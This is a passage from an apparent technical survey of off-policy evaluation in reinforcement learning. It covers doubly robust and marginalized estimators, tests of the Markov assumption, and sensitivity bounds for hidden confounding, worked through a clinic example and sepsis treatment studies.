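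The wrong fitted model also had a lower error, 0.41, than the doubly robust estimator with all its components correct. But the model's bias of 0.38 remains however much data the analyst collects, while the doubly robust error falls to 0.37 at 2,000 trajectories and keeps falling. In this simulation, the wrong model is therefore the better choice only below about 2,000 trajectories.

### Cross-fitting

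The correction works only if the model's errors on the scored patients resemble its errors in general. A flexible model can memorise the returns of the patients it was fitted to, so that its errors on them are zero. If those same patients are scored, the correction is also zero, and the doubly robust estimate equals the overfitted model's estimate.

*Cross-fitting* prevents this. The analyst splits the trajectories into parts, fits the Q-values and logging probabilities on all parts but one, computes scores for the part left out, and repeats this for each part. Each trajectory must stay within a single part, because steps from the same patient are not independent.

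According to Uehara and colleagues, the cross-fitted estimator reaches the variance limit if the errors in the Q-values and in the weights both shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$. With 10,000 trajectories, $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.1, while the usual statistical error, $n^{-1/2}$, is 0.01. The Q-values and the weights can each be fairly inaccurate because the estimate's remaining error is the product of their errors, as in the clipping example. Many machine learning methods can meet this condition when the history is short, but it becomes harder to meet as the history gains more variables.

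Jiang and Li also require that the candidate policy be chosen without the trajectories used to estimate its value. A search over the log favours policies that happened to look good on it, so the same trajectories cannot give an unbiased estimate of the chosen policy's value. The same data can be used to fit the Q-values and find the policy, but the policy's value must be estimated on new data.

### Intervals and lower bounds

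The plain, per-decision and cross-fitted doubly robust estimates are averages of one score per trajectory, so a 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For "always treat" with 1,000 patients, the interval is about 0.58 to 0.86 with plain weighting and 0.65 to 0.79 with the doubly robust estimator.

This formula doesn't apply to self-normalised estimates, MAGIC or fitted Q-evaluation, because their trajectories don't contribute independent scores. The analyst can often bootstrap whole trajectories for these methods, as with model simulation.

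The survey tested 95% intervals at horizon 8 with 1,000 trajectories. Over 1,000 repetitions, they contained the true value 94.3% of the time for plain weighting, 95.3% for per-decision weighting and 94.5% for the doubly robust estimator. The weight's variance at that horizon is only 14.4. At horizon 32 or 64, the variance could not be estimated reliably from the log, so the same formula would give intervals that are far too narrow.

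Someone who must decide whether a policy is safe may want a guarantee that holds for any distribution of returns. *High-confidence* evaluation gives a lower bound of this kind. The analyst first rescales the returns so that none is negative. Next, the analyst fixes a ceiling $c$ in advance and replaces every weighted return above $c$ with $c$, which can only lower the average. If $\bar Z$ is the average of the results and $\hat\sigma^2$ their variance, the true value is, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, no lower than

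$$\bar Z-\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2\log(2/\alpha)}{n}}-\frac{7c\,\log(2/\alpha)}{3(n-1)} .$$

With 1,000 clinic patients, $\alpha=0.05$ and a ceiling equal to the largest possible weight, nothing gets clipped. If the averages equal their true values, the guaranteed lower bound for "always treat" is 0.43, compared with 0.60 from a one-sided normal approximation. For the best rule, the bounds are 0.72 and 0.75. The gap is larger for "always treat" because its ceiling is 11.1, compared with 1.2 for the best rule. Thomas and Brunskill remark that guaranteed bounds often need an impractical amount of data, and that researchers use approximate ones instead.

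Guarantees usually assume that the analyst knows the logging probabilities. *PERRY* (2025), which uses auxiliary data to construct intervals, makes this assumption but also applies its methods where the probabilities have to be estimated. Hospital records usually require such estimation, and an interval that ignores the uncertainty it adds will be too narrow.

Intervals can be wide even when the probabilities are known. The survey describes an analysis of 37 people from the HeartSteps trial, in which phones sent sedentary adults randomised suggestions to be active, up to five times a day for 42 days. The analysis used ratios of state frequencies rather than products of weights. It estimated that sending suggestions only when people were at home or work would add about 55 steps (22%) in the half hour after each decision, compared with sending none. But the interval for the difference on the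 log scale ran from −0.016 to 0.402, so the data are also consistent with no effect.

### Benchmark comparisons

The largest comparison from this period is *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* by Voloshin, Le and colleagues (first version 2019, final version 2021). They tested 33 methods in eight simulated environments, with horizons from 2 to 1,000 decisions, and recorded which methods came within 10% of the best one in each condition.

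No method was consistently best. MAGIC combined with fitted Q-evaluation was near the top most often, but only in 30.0% of conditions, followed by fitted Q-evaluation on its own at 23.7%. Among the pure weighting methods, the self-normalised per-decision estimate usually did best.

Contrary to common belief, adding weights to a model often made its estimates worse, particularly when the environment was random, the logging policy had to be estimated or the horizon was long. In a random environment, the weights amplify noise that the model cannot remove, as in Jiang and Li's formula. Weights helped consistently when data were plentiful or the model was badly wrong, for instance when the experimenters hid part of the state. In the Atari game Enduro, with 1,000 steps and rare rewards, no purely model-based or regression method convincingly beat the plain average of the logged returns, which ignores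 the candidate policy.

Voloshin and colleagues also tested whether the horizon matters more than the difference between the policies. Starting from a short horizon and similar policies, they lengthened the horizon in one experiment and made the policies more different in another, keeping $C^H$ the same in both. The longer horizon increased the errors about 10-fold, and the more different policies increased them about 100-fold. Problems with the same $C^H$ can therefore differ greatly in difficulty, and the bound does not distinguish them.

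These benchmarks are now several years old, but newer comparisons show similar results for weighting. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) tests classic estimators on simulated robot control. Weighted estimates still vanished or exploded when the candidate policy chose 90% of the logged actions and the other 10% were random. Over 100 steps, the chance that a trajectory contains no random action is $0.9^{100}$, about 1 in 38,000. The paper proposes a competing neural method, so the older ones may not have been tuned carefully, but tuning would not fix this failure because it follows from how the weights are calculated.

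Medical researchers have responded by reporting several estimates. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) reports model simulation, fitted Q-evaluation, self-normalised weighting and the weighted doubly robust estimator, because their biases and variances differ. A large disagreement among them means that at least one is inaccurate. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it may seem, because the doubly robust estimate uses the fitted Q-values and all four methods assume sequential ignorability.

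*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) relies on a doubly robust estimate. It fits the clinicians' policy without the test patients, averages three fitted Q-models for each candidate and clips the logarithms of the weights. It then repeats the analysis without clipping, which seems worth copying. If clipping hardly changes the estimate, either the large weights were unimportant or the Q-values were good enough to make up for them. If clipping changes it a lot, the estimate depends on a few patients, whom the analyst can identify.

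## What the Markov assumption buys, and what breaks without it

Whole-trajectory weights fail at long horizons because they treat every sequence of actions as a separate case. Two patients who are equally ill today count as different cases if their treatments differed a month ago. If those earlier treatments no longer matter once we know how ill the patients are, we can group the two together, and the variance need not grow exponentially with the horizon.

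### What makes a state Markov

A state is *Markov* if, given the state and the action, the rest of the recorded history does not help to predict the reward or the next state:

$$P(S_{t+1},R_t\mid h_t,A_t)=P(S_{t+1},R_t\mid S_t,A_t).$$

Illness at the clinic's second visit is a Markov state because recovery does not depend directly on the first treatment. The full history is always a Markov state because it leaves nothing out.

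Shi (2025), in *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, separates the Markov assumption from stationarity, under which the probabilities are also the same at every decision. If both hold, some policy that uses only the current state does at least as well as any policy that uses the whole history, so a program searching for a good policy has far fewer to consider.

The state must also contain whatever information the candidate policy uses. Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, study a candidate policy that treats patients more cautiously when the last outcome is missing from the log. They therefore add a variable to the state for whether the last outcome was observed, and assume that the enlarged state is Markov.

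The Markov assumption concerns prediction, while sequential ignorability concerns why the logged actions were chosen, and either can hold without the other. A trial that randomises every treatment satisfies ignorability by design, but today's blood pressure may still be a poor summary of a patient's past. The two simulated logs of Bareinboim and colleagues in the second section were both Markov, yet nobody could tell from them whether the actions had any effect. The g-formula needs ignorability but does not need a short Markov state. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the Markov restriction lets an analyst compress the history but does not replace the causal assumption. Careless compression can violate both assumptions, because if the analyst drops any part of the history that influenced the doctors, that part becomes a hidden cause of their actions.

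### Pooling visits to the same state

The one-state problem of Jiang and Xie from the last section, where the logging policy picks between two actions with equal probability, shows how large the gain can be. Suppose there are 50 decisions, each reward is 1 or 0 with equal chance, and the candidate always takes the first action. A logged trajectory matches the candidate throughout with probability $2^{-50}$, about one in $10^{15}$, so whole-trajectory weighting will almost certainly have no matching trajectory to use. But every action sequence passes through the same state, so we can pool steps from all the trajectories. A log of 100 trajectories contains about 2,500 steps with the first action. Their average reward has a standard error of 0.01, so the estimated return is about 25 with a standard error of 0.5.

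With more states, the analyst must also allow for the candidate visiting them at different rates. The per-decision estimate from the last section multiplies each reward $R_t$ by the weight $W_t$. If the state is Markov and both policies act on it alone, the reward depends on the past only through $S_t$ and $A_t$. The analyst can then replace $W_t$ by its average over all logged trajectories with the same state and action at decision $t$, and the estimate keeps the same mean. That average is

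$$w_t(s,a)=\mathbb E_\mu[W_t\mid S_t=s,A_t=a]=\frac{d^{\pi}_t(s)}{d^{\mu}_t(s)}\cdot\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)},$$

where $d^{\pi}_t(s)$ is the probability of being in state $s$ at decision $t$ under policy $\pi$. This *marginal ratio* has two factors at any horizon, while $W_t$ has $t$.

In the clinic, 42% of patients in the log are ill at the second visit, compared with 40% under "always treat". A well patient treated at the second visit gets a weight of $(0.60/0.58)\times10\approx10.3$ whether or not she had the first treatment. Her whole-trajectory weight would be 11.1 if she had it and 0 if she did not. With exact ratios, switching from whole-trajectory weights reduces the variance per patient only from 5.11 to 4.70, because there is only one earlier decision to leave out of the weight.

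The analyst does not know $d^{\pi}_t$, the frequencies under a policy that nobody ran. Xie, Ma and Wang (2019), in *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling*, estimate them one decision at a time:

1. Start with the frequencies of the first states in the log.
2. For each state, take the logged visitors, weight each by the single ratio $\pi(a\mid s)/\mu(a\mid s)$ for the action that followed, and compute the weighted share that moved to each next state.
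3. Multiply the current frequencies by these shares to get the frequencies at the next decision, and repeat.
4. Estimate the average reward in each state with the same single ratios, multiply by the frequencies and add everything up.

For a log with enough visits to every state, they prove that the mean squared error is at most

$$\frac{4\,\tau_a\tau_s}{n}\big(H\sigma^2+H^3R_{\max}^2\big),$$

where $\tau_a$ is the largest ratio of action probabilities, $\tau_s$ the largest ratio of state frequencies, $\sigma^2$ the noise in a single reward and $R_{\max}$ the largest average reward. Doubling the horizon multiplies this bound by at most eight if the ratios stay the same, whereas it squares the factor $C^H$ in the bound for plain weighting. When rewards arrive at every decision, the value itself grows in proportion to $H$, so the relative error grows only like $\sqrt H$. Xie and colleagues saw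 that growth in a simulation with 1,024 trajectories.

The factor $\tau_s$ can still be very large. If a state can be reached only by making 20 particular yes-or-no choices in a row, and the logging policy chose each option with equal probability, about one trajectory in a million gets there. A candidate that always makes those choices then has a state ratio of about a million. The Markov assumption lets us use data from trajectories that reached a state by a different route, but the log must still contain visits to the states that the candidate would reach.

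In the home-visiting simulation from the last section, the states are easy to reach. The survey gives variances for both kinds of weight, and its figures for the state-frequency ratios $d^\pi_t/d^\mu_t$ are totals over all decisions.

| Horizon | Variance of whole-trajectory weight | Variance of state ratios, summed over decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.8 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 14.4 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 256 | 1.27 |
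| 32 | 73,000 | 2.92 |
| 64 | 5.8 billion | 6.28 |

The variance at a single decision levels off at about 0.1. The one remaining action ratio multiplies the second moment by at most 1.64 in this simulation, so about 180 trajectories give an effective sample size of at least 100 at any decision. Whole-trajectory weights required 580 billion trajectories at horizon 64.

At horizon 16 with 2,000 trajectories, the marginal estimator's error was 0.21. This was lower than that of any weighted estimator compared in the last section, but still about twice the fitted model's error.

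The bound of Xie and colleagues exceeds the theoretical minimum by a factor of $H$. *Asymptotically Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Yin and Wang, 2020) removes that factor with an estimator that counts how often each state and action led to each next state, then applies the candidate policy's known action probabilities to the counts. The estimator reaches the minimum as the log grows, with an error of order $H^2/n$, and does not need the logging probabilities.

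But this is a table of frequencies used as a model, and Yin and Wang themselves call marginal estimators essentially model-based. In the clinic, it is the g-formula computed by counting, with illness as the state. So with few states and actions, there is no difference between weighting and modelling. The version with action ratios is still useful when there are too many actions to count, as when doses are continuous.

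### The lowest possible variance for each kind of process

The last section gave a lower limit on the variance for processes that may depend on the whole history. Uehara and colleagues also give the limit for a Markov process, where the marginal ratio takes the place of the whole-trajectory weight:

$$\frac1n\Big(\operatorname{Var}[V_1(S_1)]+\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb E_\mu\big[w_t(S_t,A_t)^2\,\operatorname{Var}(R_t+V_{t+1}(S_{t+1})\mid S_t,A_t)\big]\Big).$$

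This limit is never larger than the one for histories, because $w_t$ is an average of $W_t$ and the square of an average cannot exceed the average of the squares. Averaging $w_t^2$ over the log is the same as averaging $w_t$ over the candidate's trajectories, so if no marginal ratio exceeds $C'$, the expression in brackets is at most $C'$ times the variance of the return under the candidate. A return between 0 and $HR_{\max}$ has a variance of at most $(HR_{\max})^2/4$, so the limit grows no faster than $H^2$.

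| Process | The next state depends on | Weight in the limit | Growth with the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Markov | The whole history and the action | Product of all ratios so far | Generally exponential |
| Markov, changing over time | The state, the action and the decision number | One marginal ratio per decision | At most quadratic if the ratios stay bounded |
| Markov, same at every decision | The state and the action | One ratio for all decisions | Long trajectories can make up for few trajectories |

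An analyst can reach the middle limit with the doubly robust formula from the last section, using $w_t$ in place of $W_t$. Knowing the logging probabilities exactly does not lower any of these limits.

The last row matters for data such as glucose monitoring, where a log may cover only a few patients for weeks. Uehara and colleagues note that if the process behaves the same way at every decision, even one sufficiently long trajectory can give a consistent estimate. Without that assumption, precision depends on the number of patients, however long each one is followed.

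A method built for the last row can fail when the process changes over time or has not reached a steady state. In one simulation by Xie and colleagues, every trajectory eventually ended in the same state, but the rewards depended on how soon it got there. They tested an estimator that uses a single long-run ratio for all decisions, and its error did not shrink as the log grew.

### When the state leaves something out

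Suppose the first treatment in the clinic makes the second one less effective. An ill patient treated at the second visit recovers with probability 0.5 after a first treatment and 0.9 without one. Everything else stays the same, including the doctors' behaviour. The analyst still uses only illness as the state at the second visit, leaving out the first action.

In a log of 10,000, there are 3,780 ill patients treated at the second visit. Of these, 3,240 had the first treatment and 540 did not, so the analyst sees a single recovery rate:

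$$\frac{3{,}240\times0.5+540\times0.9}{3{,}780}\approx0.557 .$$

Fitted Q-evaluation uses this rate for every candidate policy:

| Policy | True value | Illness as the state | Whole-trajectory weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat first, then only the ill | $0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.5=0.74$ | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Skip the first treatment, then treat only the ill | $0.4\times0.9+0.6\times0.9=0.90$ | 0.69 | 0.90 |

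The ranking flips, so the clinic would choose a policy that cures 16 fewer patients per hundred than the alternative. A larger log would make the two estimates more precise but would not correct them. The marginal estimator gives the same 0.76 and 0.69 because it averages over the same groups. The doubly robust estimator with marginal ratios also gives these values, because leaving out the first action makes both its Q-values and its ratios wrong.

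The errors differ greatly in size because the pooled rate reflects the mix of histories under the doctors' policy. Of the ill patients treated at the second visit, 86% had received the first treatment, so the rate is nearly right for a policy that always gives the first treatment and badly wrong for one that never does. For the doctors' policy, the illness-only analysis gives 0.739, exactly the average in the log. Simulating the natural course, the check described in the third section, would therefore not reveal these errors.

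Whole-trajectory weights remain unbiased because they depend only on the doctors' probabilities of taking each action, which have not changed, and not on predictions from the state. But they give noisier estimates, because in a log of 1,000 patients only 90 on average follow the second policy, each with a weight of 11.1. The plain estimate of 0.90 has a standard error of about 10 points, and the self-normalised estimate has one of about 3. These estimates are still accurate enough to find the better policy here, but they would not be over fifty visits.

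### Testing whether a state is Markov

Unlike ignorability, the Markov property has consequences that an analyst can check in the log. In the altered clinic, the analyst only needs to compare ill patients who had the second treatment by whether they also had the first. Their recovery rates are 50% and 90%, which violates the Markov property. With many continuous measurements, no two patients have the same state, so the comparison needs models.

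*Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first valid test of the Markov assumption in sequential decision making. The test uses one model to predict the next state from the current state and action, and another to predict the previous state and action from the current ones. If the state is Markov, the two models' errors are uncorrelated, so their product averages zero. The average is still zero if only one of the models is correct, as with the doubly robust estimator, and moderate errors in both have little effect on the test.

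The test applies sines and cosines with many random frequencies to the variables before making the predictions, so that it can detect relationships of any shape. It rejects the Markov property if the largest average product is further from zero than would be likely by chance. The theory assumes that the logging policy chooses actions based only on the current state.

The altered clinic illustrates the idea without sines and cosines. Among ill patients treated at the second visit, the forward error is recovery (1 or 0) minus 0.557, and the backward error is the first treatment (1 or 0) minus 0.857. The product of the two errors averages −0.049, compared with zero in the original clinic.

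A test may fail to reject because there is too little data. Suppose the two recovery rates were 0.6 and 0.7. A log of 1,000 patients would contain about 324 and 54 patients in the two groups, and the difference between their recovery rates would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. A simple comparison would detect the gap about three times in ten. The gap would still bias the illness-only value of "skip the first treatment, then treat only the ill", shifting it from 0.78 to 0.73.

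### Adding history to the state

If the test rejects the Markov assumption, the analyst can include more of the past in the state. Shi and colleagues suggest starting with the latest measurements, then adding those from one decision earlier, and so on until the test stops rejecting.

Shi applied this to six people with type 1 diabetes, each with eight weeks of records divided into hours. The state holds average glucose, calories eaten and exercise, the action is one of four insulin levels, and the reward is negative whenever glucose leaves the normal range. At the 5% level, two tests rejected a state covering one, two or three hours, and neither rejected four. Shi also learned a policy for each of ten history lengths on three patients, estimated its value on the other three by fitted Q-evaluation, and averaged over all such splits. The estimated return was highest with four hours of history,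 at −52.6, compared with −90.8 with one hour.

The gain over using one hour is large, but the case for exactly four hours is much weaker. The returns for two, five and eight hours were −57.5, −56.2 and −54.9, and six patients are too few to distinguish such similar returns. The evaluation method also relies on a Markov state, so it is not an independent check. One of the tests came close to rejecting every length from four to ten hours, with p-values between 0.066 and 0.103, though Shi notes that this test sometimes rejects too often.

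Using the same data to choose the state and estimate the value also makes the usual confidence intervals unreliable. Uehara and colleagues suggest choosing the state with half of the trajectories and estimating the value with the other half.

Conditioning on longer histories makes estimates less precise because fewer patients share each history. In the altered clinic, adding the first action to the state fixes the bias, but the estimate for "skip the first treatment, then treat only the ill" then uses data from 540 patients instead of 3,780.

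Suppose the state in the one-state process is extended to include the last $k-1$ actions. A logged step then has probability $2^{-k}$ of matching a candidate that always takes the first action, and the second moment of the marginal ratio is $2^k$, which is 16 for $k=4$ and 1,024 for $k=10$. This moment grows exponentially with the length of the memory, not the horizon. If the state is the whole history, $k$ grows with the horizon, and Jiang and Xie point out that the marginal ratio becomes the whole-trajectory weight again, so its advantage disappears.

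### When no recent history is enough

Some processes have a hidden state that the log records only through noisy signals. In the *tiger problem*, a standard example, a tiger sits behind one of two doors. At each step, a player can open a door or listen, and listening indicates the wrong door 15% of the time. Shi and colleagues show why no fixed number of recent observations gives a Markov state in such a process. The hidden state influences every observation, so an older observation still helps predict the next one after the analyst accounts for the recent ones.

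In 500 simulations of the tiger problem, the test rejected the Markov assumption almost every time with at least 100 trajectories and up to seven steps of history. When the observations included the tiger's true position, the test rejected it about 5% of the time, which was the chosen error rate.

A good summary of the past can still be short. As long as nobody opens a door, the number of sounds from the left minus the number from the right is a Markov state, because it determines the probability that the tiger is on the left. But this summary depends on the whole past, and the analyst has to know how the sounds relate to the tiger to construct it.

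When the right summary is unknown, whole-trajectory weights still work, provided the logging policy acted on recorded information with known probabilities. They may be the best choice at short horizons. If the log occasionally includes the full state, a compromise is possible. Xie and colleagues tested one on a process whose true state is visible only at every other decision, using marginal ratios at the visible states and multiplying action ratios only in between. The logging policy chose between two actions at random, while the candidate chose them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, so each decision multiplies the second moment of the whole-trajectory weight by 1.36. The second moment is therefore 1.85 after two decisions and about 5 million after fifty. Their estimator beat both plain and self-normalised per-decision weighting there.

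Another group of methods uses later observations as stand-ins for the hidden state. The survey describes *future-dependent value functions*, which take future observations as input and are fitted using past ones. The aim is a function whose average, given the hidden state, equals the value of that state.

In the tiger problem, suppose the value is 1 if the tiger is on the left and 0 if it is on the right. The analyst needs numbers $b_L$ and $b_R$, one for each sound, such that

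$$0.85\,b_L+0.15\,b_R=1,\qquad 0.15\,b_L+0.85\,b_R=0 .$$

The solution is $b_L\approx1.21$ and $b_R\approx-0.21$. If listening were wrong 45% of the time, the solution would be 5.5 and −4.5, so the estimate would be much noisier. If it were wrong half the time, no solution would exist. These methods therefore avoid long products of ratios only if the observations carry enough information about the hidden state. According to Jiang and Xie, they also need different coverage conditions, and guarantees for them with flexible function classes are fairly recent.

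Wei and colleagues note that policy values in partly observed problems often cannot be identified without strong assumptions. The difficulty is greatest when the people who chose the logged actions could see the hidden state. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) points out that if the actions have hidden causes but the recorded state is still Markov, those causes must be memoryless, which rules out a lasting trait such as a patient's frailty. It advises analysts who worry about such traits, and who find that the tests above reject the Markov assumption, to collect richer measurements or use methods for partly observed states.

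## Unrecorded reasons for the logged actions

Adding history to the state helps only if the log contains the variables that influenced both the actions and the outcomes. In intensive care, the log omits much of what a doctor knows about a patient.

The best-known attempt to derive a treatment policy from such logs concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski and co-authors published *The artificial intelligence clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. Their program chose doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Its policy had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' own. In a separate group of patients, mortality was lowest where the clinicians' doses happened to match the program's.

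That mortality comparison has the flaw described in the first section. If the program and the clinicians agree mostly about milder cases, patients whose treatment matched the program's advice will die less often than the others, even if the advice is bad. Gottesman and co-authors, several of whom had worked on the 2018 study, raised two broader problems in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019). Even a large database may contain few patients relevant to a new policy, which is the effective sample size problem from the fourth section. The program may also lack variables that influenced the clinicians. If such a variable affects the outcome as well, it is a *hidden confounder*, and sequential ignorability fails.

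Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, explain why intensive-care logs are prone to missing the reasons for treatment. Clinicians act on how a patient looks and what the patient tells them, and hospital records rarely code either. Emergency patients often have no earlier record at the hospital, so the log can miss other illnesses. For example, undiagnosed heart failure can delay the diagnosis of sepsis and therefore the antibiotics. It also makes death more likely, so estimates from the log will exaggerate the harm of giving antibiotics late.

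### The clinic without its illness column

Suppose the clinic's log did not record who was ill at the second visit, though the doctors saw the illness and acted on it. The g-formula then has no state to average over, so it returns the recovery rate among patients whose actions match the policy. These rates are the plain averages from the first section, 0.63 for "always treat" and 0.86 for "treat first and never again". The true values are 0.72 and 0.66.

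Weighting gives the same wrong answers. After a first treatment, 42% of patients got a second one, so every patient treated at both visits gets a weight of $1/(0.9\times0.42)\approx2.65$. The weighted recovery rate is 0.63. The doubly robust estimate is also 0.63, because its Q-values and its weights both leave out illness.

The usual diagnostics look better than before. The weights average exactly one. In a log of 1,000 patients, the effective sample size for "always treat" rises from 140 to 378, because the 54 well patients no longer have large weights, and the standard error falls from 3.5 points to 2.5. As in the first section, more data would reduce the standard error further but would not remove the bias.

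Bareinboim and colleagues give the one-decision example mentioned in the second section, in which weighting and dynamic programming both return 0 and the true value is 0.4. The hidden variable is the patient's age, spread evenly from 0 to 1. Doctors give treatment A only to patients older than 0.8, and patients on A recover only if they are younger than 0.4. Nobody in the log who got A recovers, but 40% would if everyone got it. Patients on treatment B recover if they are younger than, say, 0.3. B's recovery rate is then 37.5% in the log but 30% in truth, so the logged rates also rank the two treatments in the wrong order. Positivity fails at every age, because patients older than 0.8 always get A and the rest always get B. The analyst cannot see this without the ages, since a fifth of all patients got A.

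When there are many decisions, the same error occurs at each one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* works through an engine-replacement problem where each period has a hidden grade, good or bad with equal probability. A low-mileage engine wears out with probability 0.7 in a bad period and 0.3 in a good one. The manager keeps such an engine with probability 0.75 in bad periods and 0.25 in good ones. Three quarters of the logged "keep" decisions therefore come from bad periods, so kept engines wear out 60% of the time in the log. Under a candidate policy that always keeps low-mileage engines, the rate would be 50%. Using the logged rate in Bellman's recursion gives a value of 4.74, but the true value is 5.34. If the log includes the grade, averaging over it gives an estimate of 5.36, which is within simulation error of the true value.

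Without the grade, no calculation on the log alone can correct the estimate. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) states more generally that the analyst needs further causal assumptions or auxiliary information. The main options differ in what the analyst must assume instead.

### Limiting the strength of the hidden factor

Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, do not try to say what the hidden factor is. They assume a limit on how much it can change the odds of an action. Let $\mu(a\mid s)$ be the logging probability that the analyst can estimate from the recorded state, and $\mu(a\mid s,u)$ the true probability for a patient whose hidden factor is $u$. The assumption is

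$$\frac1\Gamma\;\le\;\frac{\mu(a\mid s,u)\,/\,(1-\mu(a\mid s,u))}{\mu(a\mid s)\,/\,(1-\mu(a\mid s))}\;\le\;\Gamma .$$

If $\Gamma=1$, there is no hidden confounding. If $\Gamma=2$, the hidden factor can at most double or halve the odds. The analyst then looks for the lowest and highest policy values that fit both the log and this limit.

In the clinic without its illness column, the calculation for "always treat" with $\Gamma=2$ goes as follows:

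1. After a first treatment, the logged probability of a second one is 0.42.
2. A patient's correct weight then lies between $0.42+0.58/2=0.71$ and $0.42+0.58\times2=1.58$ times the weight computed from the log.
3. The weights must keep the same average. In the extreme case a third of the patients have the largest weight and two thirds the smallest, because $\tfrac13\times1.58+\tfrac23\times0.71=1$.
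4. For the lowest value, give the largest weights to patients who did not recover, which gives $0.629\times0.71\approx0.45$. For the highest, give them to patients who did recover, which gives 0.74.

The table repeats this for other limits, ignoring sampling error.

| Limit $\Gamma$ | "Always treat" (true value 0.72) | "Treat first and never again" (true value 0.66) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
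| 2 | 0.45 to 0.74 | 0.80 to 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.39 to 0.77 | 0.74 to 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.34 to 0.80 | 0.62 to 0.91 |
| 12.4 | 0.29 to 0.83 | 0.53 to 0.91 |

The last row is the correct one because the doctors treat 90% of ill patients, which makes their odds of treatment 12.4 times the odds for the whole group. The two intervals start to overlap only at a $\Gamma$ of about 2.6. An analyst who stopped at $\Gamma = 2$ would wrongly conclude that "treat first and never again" wins, even if a hidden factor doubles the odds of treatment.

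With this method, the possible bias depends on $\Gamma$, which we can't determine from the log. *Generalizing Off-Policy Evaluation From a Causal Perspective For Sequential Decision-Making* (Parbhoo, Joshi and Doshi-Velez, 2021) suggests asking experts how much confounding is plausible. That seems sensible, and a clinician would probably know that a sick-looking patient is far more than twice as likely to get a drug. But the experts' answers may make the interval too wide to choose a policy. In the example with hidden ages, no finite $\Gamma$ is large enough, because young patients never get treatment A.

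### Hidden factors at every decision

The clinic's calculation allows hidden confounding only at the second visit. If a hidden factor can act at every decision, the possible errors in the weights multiply across decisions. With 18 decisions and a limit of 1.5, the weight of a patient who received rare actions could be wrong by a factor approaching $1.5^{18}$, or about 1,500. Namkoong and colleagues conclude that even a small amount of confounding per decision can cause a bias that grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

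They therefore study cases where only one decision has hidden causes. Their example is a sepsis team that decides on antibiotics when the patient arrives, perhaps for unrecorded reasons, and then follows standard protocols based on recorded vital signs and laboratory results. The method finds the worst case by regression, with a loss that penalises predictions above the recorded outcome $\Gamma$ times as heavily as predictions below it. According to the survey, this could certify which of two policies was better up to a $\Gamma$ above five, while bounds that allowed confounding at every decision became uninformative near 1.5. The sepsis and autism patients in these tests were simulated. These values of $\Gamma$ are on a different scale from Kallus and Zhou's, which compares one patient's odds with the average. Namkoong and colleagues compare the odds for two patients with the same record,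 and on their scale the clinic's hidden illness has a $\Gamma$ of 81.

The assumption that only one decision is confounded is plausible for the first dose of antibiotics, but much less plausible for fluids and vasopressors, which doctors adjust every few hours while looking at the patient.

Kallus and Zhou instead allow a hidden factor at every decision but assume that past actions do not influence it. The factor could be socio-economic status, which is fixed from the start, or a random shock that is new each time. Under this assumption they can bound a policy's long-run average reward, but more data would narrow the estimate only to an interval, not to a single number. Finding the ends of the interval exactly is a hard optimisation problem, so they use approximations and test them on a small simulated grid.

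*Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) derives worst-case bounds for finite horizons when the hidden factor is new in each period. The survey describes a related method for backward regression. At each step, the method lowers the predicted value by an amount that depends on the average of the worst outcomes, much as the clinic's calculation gave extra weight to patients who did not recover. With limits between 1.4 and 2.5, it moved the recommended policy for sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, a public intensive-care database, away from fluids and towards vasopressors, which the survey says agrees with earlier clinical meta-analyses.

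The assumption behind these methods would fail for illness in the clinic, because the first treatment makes illness less likely. It probably also fails for severity in sepsis, because what a doctor notices at the bedside in the afternoon depends partly on that morning's treatment.

### Mediators, instruments and proxies

Some logs contain a *mediator*, a variable through which the action has its effects. In the clinic, suppose that after a first treatment the doctor either writes a prescription or does not. Of the patients with a prescription, 80% take the drug, and the rest do not because the pharmacy has run out. Of those without one, 20% get the drug elsewhere. The log records the prescription and whether the patient took the drug, but not who was ill. Taking the drug is the mediator, because the prescription affects recovery only through it.

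Among patients with a prescription, 62.9% of those who took the drug recovered and 38.6% of those who did not. Without a prescription the figures are 78.6% and 85.9%. Within each group, illness has no influence on who took the drug, so these comparisons are fair. The analyst averages over the two groups in proportion to their size:

$$0.42\times0.629+0.58\times0.786=0.72,\qquad 0.42\times0.386+0.58\times0.859=0.66 .$$

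These are the true values of taking and not taking the drug, obtained without the illness column. Prescribing to everyone would give a recovery rate of $0.8\times0.72+0.2\times0.66\approx0.71$, while the plain recovery rate among patients with a prescription is only 0.58.

Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Policy Confidence Interval Estimation with Confounded Markov Decision Process*, extend this calculation to long sequences of decisions. They require that the action affects the reward and the next state only through the mediator, and that no hidden factor affects both the action and the mediator, or both the mediator and what follows. Like Kallus and Zhou, they assume that past actions do not influence the hidden factors.

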